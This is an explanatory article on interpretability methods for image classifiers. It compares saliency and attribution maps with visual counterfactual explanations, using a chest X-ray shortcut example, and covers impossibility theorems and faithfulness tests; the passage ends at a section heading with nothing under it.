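# Visual counterfactual explanations compared with saliency and attribution maps: faithfulness and usefulness

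## What do saliency maps and visual counterfactuals show?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tumour" or "healthy tissue". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got its label. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain individual decisions after the fact. A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of the picture by its contribution to the classifier's output. A visual counterfactual is a slightly edited version of the picture that the same classifier labels differently.

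Suppose a classifier is trained to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Pneumonia appears on an X-ray mostly as opacity, a whitish haze over lung that should look dark. If most of the pneumonia images in the training data came from one hospital, whose machine stamps a small mark in the corner, the network can reduce its training errors by using the mark as well as the haze. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

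The network computes a score for how strongly it predicts a class, then uses that score to assign a label. With two classes, one score is enough. The label is "pneumonia" if the score is above zero and "no pneumonia" if it is below zero, and the images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. Here are invented scores for one patient's X-ray and three edited copies of it.

| Lung opacity | Corner mark | Score | Decision |
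|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | pneumonia |
| yes | no | −1 | no pneumonia |
| no | yes | −2 | no pneumonia |
| no | no | −4 | no pneumonia |

Neither feature is enough on its own. This classifier would miss the same patient's pneumonia at any hospital that does not stamp its images, and an explanation should reveal this kind of failure.

### Making a heatmap

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if a single pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network. Very close to the given image, the score behaves like a sum of the pixels weighted by these derivatives. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels), so a bright spot over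 the corner mark means that the score is sensitive there, but doesn't show whether more ink would raise or lower it.

Grad-CAM works on larger units than pixels. A convolutional network runs the image through layers of filters, and each filter yields a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, and add up the weighted maps:

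$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because they want only the evidence for the class in question, and a negative cell probably belongs to another object in the picture. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software then stretches it over the full image. One highlighted cell could cover the whole hospital mark and part of the shoulder.

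Plain gradients have a weakness where the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input plainly raised the output. Dense haze on an X-ray could do the same: a little more or less of it changes nothing, so the gradient vanishes at the very feature that pushed the score up. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along the whole straight line from a reference input $x'$, an image that stands for "nothing there" (they suggest a black one), to the actual image $x$:

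$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope of one half, times the distance of 2, gives the input a contribution of 1, which is the full change. In general, the contributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property known as completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a pixel with the same value as in the reference gets a contribution of zero, whatever its effect on the classifier. This matters for X-rays because clear lung is dark, so with a black reference it tends to get a small contribution even when the decision is "no pneumonia".

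Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires the relevance in each layer to add up to the same total. In the paper's worked example, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, a total of 2, they receive 9 and −3, which add up to 6. Pixels can therefore count against the decision as well as for it. The paper defines LRP as a set of constraints and leaves the exact splitting rule open, so two people using LRP may get different maps for the same decision. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks that return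 the same scores for every possible image can get different LRP maps, because the map depends on the network's internal structure.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random selections of them. It records the classifier's probability for each altered copy, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and allowing only a few patches a non-zero coefficient (ten in the paper's image examples). The coefficients form the heatmap, and the linear model is meant to match the classifier only for images close to the original, a property the paper calls local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that patches cannot explain some predictions. If a model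 labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, and the same would be true of an X-ray classifier that reacted to the overall exposure of the film.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average score, before any features are known, and add the features one at a time. Each feature's value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. For the X-ray, let the score of the image with neither feature, −4, stand in for that average. The opacity adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the mark, so its value is 4. The mark adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 7, the difference between −4 and the full image's score of 3. The number of orders grows so quickly with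 the number of features that exact computation soon becomes infeasible. However, Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its heuristic weights. They call this version Kernel SHAP, and in practice it runs on a sample of the possible feature combinations.

These numbers depend on the reference chosen to represent absence. If the reference is instead an X-ray with the same opacity but no mark, which scores −1, the opacity gets no credit because it doesn't differ between image and reference, and the mark gets all 4 points of the difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the product of two numbers. At the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each number half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second number when the reference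 is (1, 0). They consider both answers correct for their respective comparisons and conclude that a heatmap means little unless its maker reports the reference with it.

### Making a counterfactual image

Counterfactual explanations entered the field with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were concerned with automated decisions about people. Their ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome would have been different, with as few and as small alterations as possible. For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

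$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde{x})<0\quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, with a score $f(x)$ above zero, and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one. The distance $d$ between them should be as small as possible, but $\tilde{x}$ must lie across the decision boundary and belong to $\mathcal{M}$, the set of images that look like real data. Implementations often relax the boundary condition and minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a term for how far the classifier's output is from the target class.

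For the X-ray in the table, the nearest counterfactual is probably the copy without the mark. Erasing the mark changes only a few hundred pixels and brings the score to −1, whereas removing the opacity changes a large part of the lungs. A single counterfactual would therefore reveal the shortcut but not the role of the opacity, although the classifier needs both. Wachter and colleagues anticipated such cases and thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the one closest to the original.

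The requirement that $\tilde{x}$ look real is the hardest to meet. Without it, the search tends to produce an adversarial example, an image with changes that people barely notice or find meaningless but that alter the classifier's decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily this happens. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the gradient indicates will often change an ordinary network's decision while the picture looks the same. Such an image meets the first two requirements well, but the radiologist would see two X-rays that look identical and have opposite labels.

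No one can write a formula for what a chest X-ray looks like, so most methods learn it from examples. They use a generator, an image model trained on many real pictures, to limit the search to images the generator could plausibly have produced. Of the five main ways to build counterfactual images, only swapping in regions from another photograph doesn't need a generator. Attempts can fail, so papers report a flip rate, the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision.

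In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest number of regions in an image that must be replaced to change the classifier's decision. The replacements come from a second photograph that the classifier already puts in the other class, so the method can only show changes that this photograph contains. The regions are swapped in the network's feature maps, without the need to create a composite image. At each step, the program tries every cell of the second image in every position of the first, keeps the swap that most increases the score for the target class, and repeats until the label changes. On a 16-by-16 grid, that takes 65,536 trials per step, so the researchers also offer a faster approximation by gradient descent. The user sees both photographs with the matching regions outlined, to show which parts of the first would have changed the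 decision if they had looked like those in the second. Goyal and colleagues also used these outlines to teach people to identify bird species.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) creates the new image content itself. It trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) explains a pneumonia classifier by building on CycleGAN, which trains one generator to turn pneumonia X-rays into healthy ones and another to do the reverse, and penalises them if a round trip does not restore the original. This cycle-consistency penalty keeps the patient's ribs and heart in place. But CycleGAN alone learns the differences between the two sets of images without using the classifier. If the pneumonia images carried hospital marks, it would learn to erase them even if the classifier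 ignored them. *GANterfactual* therefore adds the classifier's decision to the training objective. More recently, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) builds cycle-consistent counterfactuals for tuberculosis and brain-tumour images.

A classifier that uses an invertible network can also serve as its own generator. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, its code, without losing information, so running it backwards recovers the image. If the score is a linear function of the code, $f=w^{\top}z+b$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, then the decision boundary is flat in the space of codes, and the shortest way to it from any point runs along $w$. Moving the code from $z$ to $z-\frac{f}{\|w\|^2}w$ reaches the boundary exactly, and a slightly longer step crosses it. Running the network backwards from the code just past the boundary produces the counterfactual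 without a search. This works only for classifiers built in this way. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues list Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals among the methods that use an invertible model to keep the edited image realistic.

Diffusion models took over once they had become the best image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, a little at a time, and can make an image out of pure noise. To edit an existing one, the program adds enough noise to blot out some of the detail and then lets the model clean it up while the classifier steers. At step $t$ the model looks at the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, $\epsilon_\theta$. Classifier guidance, as Oueslati and colleagues set it out, corrects that prediction with the gradient of the classifier's probability for the target class $y$:

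$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

$\bar{\alpha}_t$ is how much of the original signal is left at step $t$. Each denoising step makes the picture both more realistic and closer to "no pneumonia".

The formula is hard to use in practice because it needs the classifier's output on noisy images, and ordinary classifiers are not trained on them. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares two ways around this. One method, DiME, estimates the finished, clean image at every step and applies the classifier to that estimate, which takes around 1,800 denoising steps for a single counterfactual. The other, DVCE, from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), adds a second classifier that is robust to adversarial examples. It follows the robust classifier's gradient, adjusted where necessary to stay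 within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier being explained. This makes the edits cleaner, but part of the guidance then comes from a classifier other than the one being explained. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues is a recent gradient-guided method.

The newest family drops gradients altogether and edits the representation of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data whose internal description of an image other programs can reuse. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, call their version DiDAE. They first collect a dictionary of directions in the representation, each of which should correspond to one visual property, say hair colour in portraits. To edit an image, the program moves its representation along a single direction $v_k$,

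$$z'=z+\delta_k v_k,$$

as far as the values seen in real data allow, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. A simple linear copy of the classifier determines which way to move. Since nothing has to be optimised for each image, the method runs up to 2,000 times as fast as its gradient-based rivals.

Using single directions also lets the program change one property at a time. The shortest path across a decision boundary usually changes everything that correlates with the label. In portraits, a step from "blond" to "not blond" can also change the person's apparent sex. On the X-ray, it could remove both the haze and the mark, and the viewer would not know which of them mattered. If the dictionary holds a direction for each, the program can make one image without the haze and another without the mark. One dataset in the DiDAE experiments is similar. It consists of tissue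 images, and the researchers arranged the training set so that the hospital always predicts the tumour label.

### Faithful, plausible, useful, actionable

Four terms distinguish the qualities people value in explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier does. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. (Papers on counterfactuals often use "plausible" more narrowly, to mean that an edited image looks real.) Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. Actionability is the extent to which it shows someone what to change in the input or the model.

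In the running example, a radiologist would find a heatmap plausible if it highlighted the hazy lung and left the corner dark, because she would have looked in the same place. But the heatmap would be wrong, since the mark in the corner supplied 3 of the 7 points. A heatmap that highlighted the corner would be more faithful, though she might well take it for a software fault. A developer could act on this second heatmap by painting over the marks and retraining the network, but the patient could do nothing with it.

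Faithfulness and usefulness can also diverge in counterfactual images. An adversarial speckle that flips the decision is faithful in a thin sense, because the classifier does respond to it, but people can't learn from it or use it to repair the classifier. The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose the generator's training data rarely included clear lungs together with a hospital mark, so the generator removes the mark when it clears the haze. The picture looks real and the decision flips. Someone comparing the two images will look at the lungs and conclude that the classifier uses opacity as a doctor would, even if removing the mark caused the flip. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues therefore rate a poor-looking counterfactual that reveals the right features above a good-looking one that does not.

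How useful an explanation is depends on the task. Knowing about the mark helps a great deal in a forward prediction task, where people guess what the classifier will decide about a new image. It doesn't help a medical student learning to recognise pneumonia, who needs to know what diseased lung looks like. Mertes and colleagues think heatmaps in general are limited here, because opacity is a matter of texture, and a heatmap shows where the relevant tissue is but not how it would have to look for the classifier to decide otherwise.

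## What does each explanation claim about the classifier?

An attribution map takes the classifier's score for the image, subtracts its score for the reference input, and divides the difference among the regions of the image. For the X-ray with the hospital mark, the Shapley values gave 4 points to the opacity and 3 to the mark. A visual counterfactual describes the effect of one particular edit. For the same X-ray, the decision changes if the mark is removed and everything else stays as it is.

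Both statements are correct but incomplete. The mark's 3 points don't show whether a fainter mark would lower the score, or how much of the mark would have to be removed to change the decision. The heatmap covers every region but doesn't show how any of them would have to change to alter the decision, whereas the counterfactual shows one such change in full and leaves out others, such as clearing the haze.

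Counterfactuals also explain a different output, the decision, whereas most attribution methods divide the score among the features. A feature can change the score a lot without changing the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, all present, and the score $A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$. The system decides "yes" when the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22, and SHAP attributes 10 points to $A_3$ and 6 to each of the others. But $A_3$ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is enough to bring the score to 1.

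Computing the Shapley values for the decision itself, with "pneumonia" counted as 1 and "no pneumonia" as 0, removes the discrepancy in this case. Even then, two classifiers that behave quite differently can have the same heatmap.

### Same heatmap, different classifiers

Suppose one classifier reports pneumonia when it finds opacity or the mark, and another only when it finds opacity and the mark.

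| Opacity | Mark | OR classifier | AND classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 |

This example uses an X-ray with both features and takes the bottom row as the reference. In the OR classifier, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. In the AND classifier, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1, which again averages to 0.5 each. The heatmaps are identical, but the counterfactuals differ because changing the OR classifier's decision requires removing both features, while removing either one changes the AND classifier's.

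The counterfactual isn't always the more informative explanation, and in this example the heatmap rules out more classifiers. A user who knows only that the image with both features gets a 1 has eight classifiers to consider, since each of the other three rows could hold a 0 or a 1. The heatmap's values of 0.5 and 0.5 narrow the eight down to two, OR and AND. A counterfactual without the mark fixes only the second row and leaves four, including a classifier that ignores opacity. The user needs both explanations to identify the AND classifier.

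Fernández-Loría and colleagues published the same pair of functions and then reproduced the effect with real loan data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression on the data and simulated a bank that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and annual income vary. SHAP attributed 0.5 to each, and bringing either to its average value would have been enough for approval. They then lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, making the bank stricter without changing the model. The applicant now needed both changes, but SHAP still attributed 0.5 to each.

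In another of their constructed examples, removing one feature is enough to flip the decision, yet that feature's Shapley value is exactly zero. The feature pushes the decision one way in some orders and the other way in equally many, so its effects cancel in the average. They blame the averaging, because a single number has to summarise a feature's effect across many combinations of the others, most of which are irrelevant to the case. Counterfactuals avoid the averaging, but a complete list of them can be long. When the researchers allowed all twelve features of this applicant's loan to vary, they listed fifteen separate counterfactual explanations for the refusal.

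The two patterns correspond to an old distinction between necessary and sufficient causes. A feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. Each feature is sufficient in the OR classifier and necessary in the AND classifier. Kommiya Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, whereas LIME and SHAP tend to find sufficient ones. They tested the top-ranked features of LIME and SHAP for necessity and sufficiency on 200 test cases from each of three income and credit datasets. They measured necessity by letting a counterfactual program change only one feature, and sufficiency by holding that feature fixed while the program could change all the others.

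On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three reached a necessity of 50%, and they often stayed below 30%. Changes to the other seventeen features could nearly always flip the decision, though the comparison is uneven because seventeen features offer many more ways to flip it than one does. Still, someone who takes "most important" to mean "would change the decision" will often be wrong. On two of the three datasets, the top features were not sufficient either, because holding one fixed hardly ever prevented a flip. The methods disagreed more on a hospital admission model with over 200 features, where the counterfactual method ranked triage features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint and SHAP demographic data.

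All of these results come from tabular data, where each column is a ready-made feature whose average can replace a removed value. Images have no such columns, so someone has to decide what counts as a region and what to fill it with when its content is removed. Whether removing a region flips the decision therefore depends on the fill.

### Same number, opposite directions

The second thing missing from an attribution is a direction, and one feature is enough to see this. Let $x$ be the size of the hospital mark, with 0 for no mark and 1 for the mark as it appears on the X-ray. Two models report pneumonia when their score is at least 0.75:

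$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le 0.5\\ 3-2x & \text{if } x>0.5\end{cases}$$

Both models give a score of 0 without the mark and 1 with it. Any method that satisfies completeness, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, must therefore give the mark an attribution of 1 in each. In Model B, Integrated Gradients reaches this total by adding 2 (a slope of 4 over half the distance) and −1 (a slope of −2 over the other half).

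The smallest change that flips the classification is to shrink the mark in Model A and to enlarge it in Model B. In Model A the mark has to shrink below 0.75, a change of 0.25. In Model B it has to grow just past 1.125, where $3-2x$ reaches 0.75, a change of 0.125. Shrinking the mark slightly in Model B raises the score, which reaches 2 at half size and falls below the threshold only when the mark is smaller than 0.1875. The attribution of 1 correctly gives the difference in score between the full mark and no mark. Reading it as "less of this would lower the score" adds a claim about the sizes in between, which is true in Model A but false in Model B.

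The counterfactual shows the correct direction of change in each case, but it can be incomplete. A user who sees only the enlarged mark for Model B doesn't learn that removing the mark would also change the classification, and might conclude that the classifier treats marks as evidence of health.

Some methods combine the two explanations by computing attributions against counterfactuals instead of a blank reference. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes one such method, Counterfactual Shapley, which draws its reference inputs from the counterfactuals of the individual case. This makes the attribution relevant to the decision, because it now divides the gap between the actual input and one on the other side of the boundary. But the number alone still doesn't show the direction of change. With the boundary point as the reference,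 the mark gets 0.25 ($1-0.75$) in both models. The reference is 0.75 for Model A and 1.125 for Model B, so the user has to see the counterfactual as well.

Explanations that tell people how to get a better decision can also be unstable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method recourse sensitive if its explanation points towards a sufficient change whenever one is within the person's reach. The nearest counterfactual always meets this condition. They prove that for some models no recourse-sensitive method can also be continuous, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations.

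Their example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and suppose that the site accepts a picture if $x^2\ge 1$ and that the user can change $x$ by at most 1. At $x=0.1$ the user can reach $1$ but not $-1$, so the explanation must be positive, which means a lighter background. At $x=-0.1$ it must be negative, which means a darker one. A continuous explanation has to pass through zero somewhere in between, and it can do so only at $x=0$. There the user could succeed in either direction, but an explanation of zero points in neither. The nearest counterfactual avoids this by switching abruptly from one direction to the other at $x=0$, so two pictures that look the same can get opposite advice. One remedy that Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to return a set of directions, which in this case would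 mean showing both the lighter and the darker background.

### The impossibility theorems

Models A and B are a small instance of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, here measured from the average score over the reference inputs. The second is linearity, which means that attributions add up when models do. If a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution comes from its own function. Taken together, for a model $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$ and a single reference $x'$, the properties leave only one possible answer:

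$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-g_j(x'_j)$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The formula uses the value of $g_j$ at only two points. The attribution is therefore the same whether $g_j$ rises, falls or stays flat around the actual input $x_j$, as long as its values at the input and the reference do not change.

The theorems show how this freedom affects what a user can infer. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, such as "Would a somewhat larger mark raise the score?" or "Does the score respond to the mark at all in this range?" She answers it from the attributions, using any rule she likes, including a random one. Sensitivity is the probability that she answers "yes" when that is right, and specificity is the probability that she answers "no" when that is right. Each is taken for the model on which her rule does worst.

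Suppose that on seeing the attributions $a$ she answers "yes" with probability $h(a)$. Some model for which "yes" is right produces $a$, and so does some model for which "no" is right. She can't tell them apart, so her sensitivity is at most $h(a)$, her specificity is at most $1-h(a)$, and

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and says "yes" with a fixed probability $p$ scores $p+(1-p)=1$, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than random guessing. More computation doesn't help, because the result holds even for exact attributions.

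The result rests on three assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that bend in the required way, which neural networks easily satisfy. At least part of the reference must lie outside the neighbourhood, or completeness would constrain the model's behaviour there. And the user must know only the attributions and the class of models. If she also knew that the score changes at a steady rate, she could do better. In the extreme case of a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the attribution by the distance from the reference gives the effect of a change of any size. Infinitesimal changes are another exception, since the gradient gives their effect by definition. In Model B the gradient at $x=1$ is −2, so a slightly larger mark lowers the score, but the gradient does not show how far this decrease continues.

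A worst-case theorem does not show how often trained networks resemble the worst case. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024), Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing at questions of this kind on trained neural networks, which suggests that the problem arises in practice. They recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly, by repeatedly changing the input and recording the output. They found that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods.

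Direct querying takes few queries when the behaviour is common. If 5% of the edits in some range would flip the decision, the probability that 90 random edits all fail to flip it is $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%. If only one edit in a million would flip it, random queries are nearly useless and a directed search is needed. Generating a counterfactual and running it through the classifier is one such search. For images, the harder part is specifying the range of edits, since random changes to pixels rarely produce anything that looks like an X-ray.

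The theorems do not cover every heatmap. A plain gradient map is not complete, because its values need not add up to the score difference. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which breaks both properties, and LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total. But maps outside the theorems can still mislead. A map of absolute gradients would give the mark 1 in Model A and 2 in Model B, so the mark would appear as a bright spot in both maps even though its effects run in opposite directions.

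The theorems don't support counterfactuals either. Their proofs depend on properties that counterfactuals don't have, so they don't establish whether a given edited image is faithful. Running the classifier once on the image shows whether the decision flips, but not whether the visible change or some meaningless change alongside it caused the flip.

The theorems limit what a user can conclude from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Later authors have sometimes overstated this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

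### Work since the theorems

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem closer to that summary. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together in the data. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when many models fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. If haze and hospital mark nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the haze, and another may produce one that relies on the mark. Faithful rankings of the two networks then differ. Averaging the attributions over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but it no longer describes any one of them. The proof is machine-checked in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem compares retrained models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study how a fixed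 model behaves near one input.

The closest thing to a reply to their theorems is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), which extends them to other methods, including counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues assume that the user already knows the class of functions the model belongs to and the model's output for one input. An explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before. Günther and colleagues regard meeting this low standard as necessary but far from sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

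Most methods are uninformative when the class of functions is complex. Gradients are informative for linear functions but not for functions that may deviate slightly from a straight line, because a tiny wiggle can give the function any slope at a single point while barely changing its predictions elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth is limited. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

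A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. For continuous functions in general it is uninformative, because it establishes the label of only one point, and a complex function can behave in any way right beside it. A strong counterfactual is provably the nearest input with a different label. It is informative even for very complex functions, because every input closer to the original must keep the original label. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search heuristically and can't give this guarantee. Image methods face a further obstacle, because the nearest input with a different label is typically an adversarial example, which they deliberately avoid.

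A weak counterfactual becomes informative if the user also knows the edited image's score and a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. The X-ray without the mark scores −1, so every image within $1/L$ of it also gets "no pneumonia". If the program had stopped just past the boundary, at −0.01, the guarantee would hold only within $0.01/L$. Counterfactual methods that minimise the distance to the original tend to stop just past the boundary, so their images illustrate the boundary well but provide little evidence about anything beyond it.

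How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Günther and colleagues count a function as ruled out only if the explanation excludes it with certainty, and they leave a probabilistic version to future work. By that standard, a developer who sees the corner highlighted in fifty heatmaps can't rule out any function, but it would still be sensible for her to check the corner. Günther and colleagues accept such uses in debugging and exploration. Their objection is to high-risk settings, where people expect to rely on what an explanation implies about other cases.

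Their proofs are for tabular data, and they leave open what follows for image classification, but they see a parallel in earlier findings about image networks. Gradients are informative in their sense when the function's slope is limited and changes slowly. The gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, whereas people can often recognise the object in the gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

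## How is the faithfulness of a saliency map tested?

Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of these differences are legitimate because the methods use different references, but a developer still needs to know whether a map describes her classifier. She has no correct map to compare it with, because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew which pixels mattered to the network would not need a map.

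The easiest way to test a saliency map is to compare it with a human annotation. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. This measures plausibility, or how well the map agrees with human judgment. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map highlights the road and is penalised for it. Tests of faithfulness instead change the image or the network and check whether the result is consistent with the map.

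### Removing parts of the image

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that are still commonly used. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and a large area is good.

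For example, the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the invented X-ray scores from the first section (3, −1, −2 and −4) into pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose the image consists of three equal regions (the opacity, the mark and a shoulder that the classifier ignores) and that deletion removes each region cleanly.

| Order of deletion | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Area |
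|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opacity, mark, shoulder | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| mark, opacity, shoulder | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| shoulder, opacity, mark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The map that ranks the shoulder first does much worse. The test uses only the ranking, so a map that gives the opacity 4 points and the mark 3 gets the same score as one that gives them 100 and 1.

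Two related measures look at a single set $R$ of highlighted regions. DeYoung and colleagues devised them for text in 2020, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

$$\mathrm{Comp}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(R)=s(x)-s(x_R),$$

where $s$ is the score, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the highlighted regions and $x_R$ is the input with nothing else. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing what matters should hurt. Sufficiency should be low, because what matters should be enough to support the decision. The two come apart on the OR and AND classifiers of the previous section. For a map that highlights only the mark, the OR classifier gives 0 on both measures, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. The AND classifier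 gives 1 on both, which reverses the verdicts.

Infidelity also tests the size of the attributions. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It treats the attributions $\phi$ as a prediction of how far the score will fall when a perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the image, and averages the squared error:

$$\mathrm{Infd}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

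For the X-ray, the Shapley values were 4 for the opacity and 3 for the mark. Removing only the opacity lowers the score by 5, and removing only the mark lowers it by 4. If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, the Shapley map is off by 1 each time and has an infidelity of 1, while a map with the values 5 and 4 has an infidelity of 0. If the perturbation removes both features, the score falls by 7. The Shapley map predicts this exactly, while the other map predicts 9 and has an infidelity of 4. The choice of perturbations therefore determines which map is more faithful. Yeh and colleagues showed that many attribution methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbations.

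### Damage from the deletion itself

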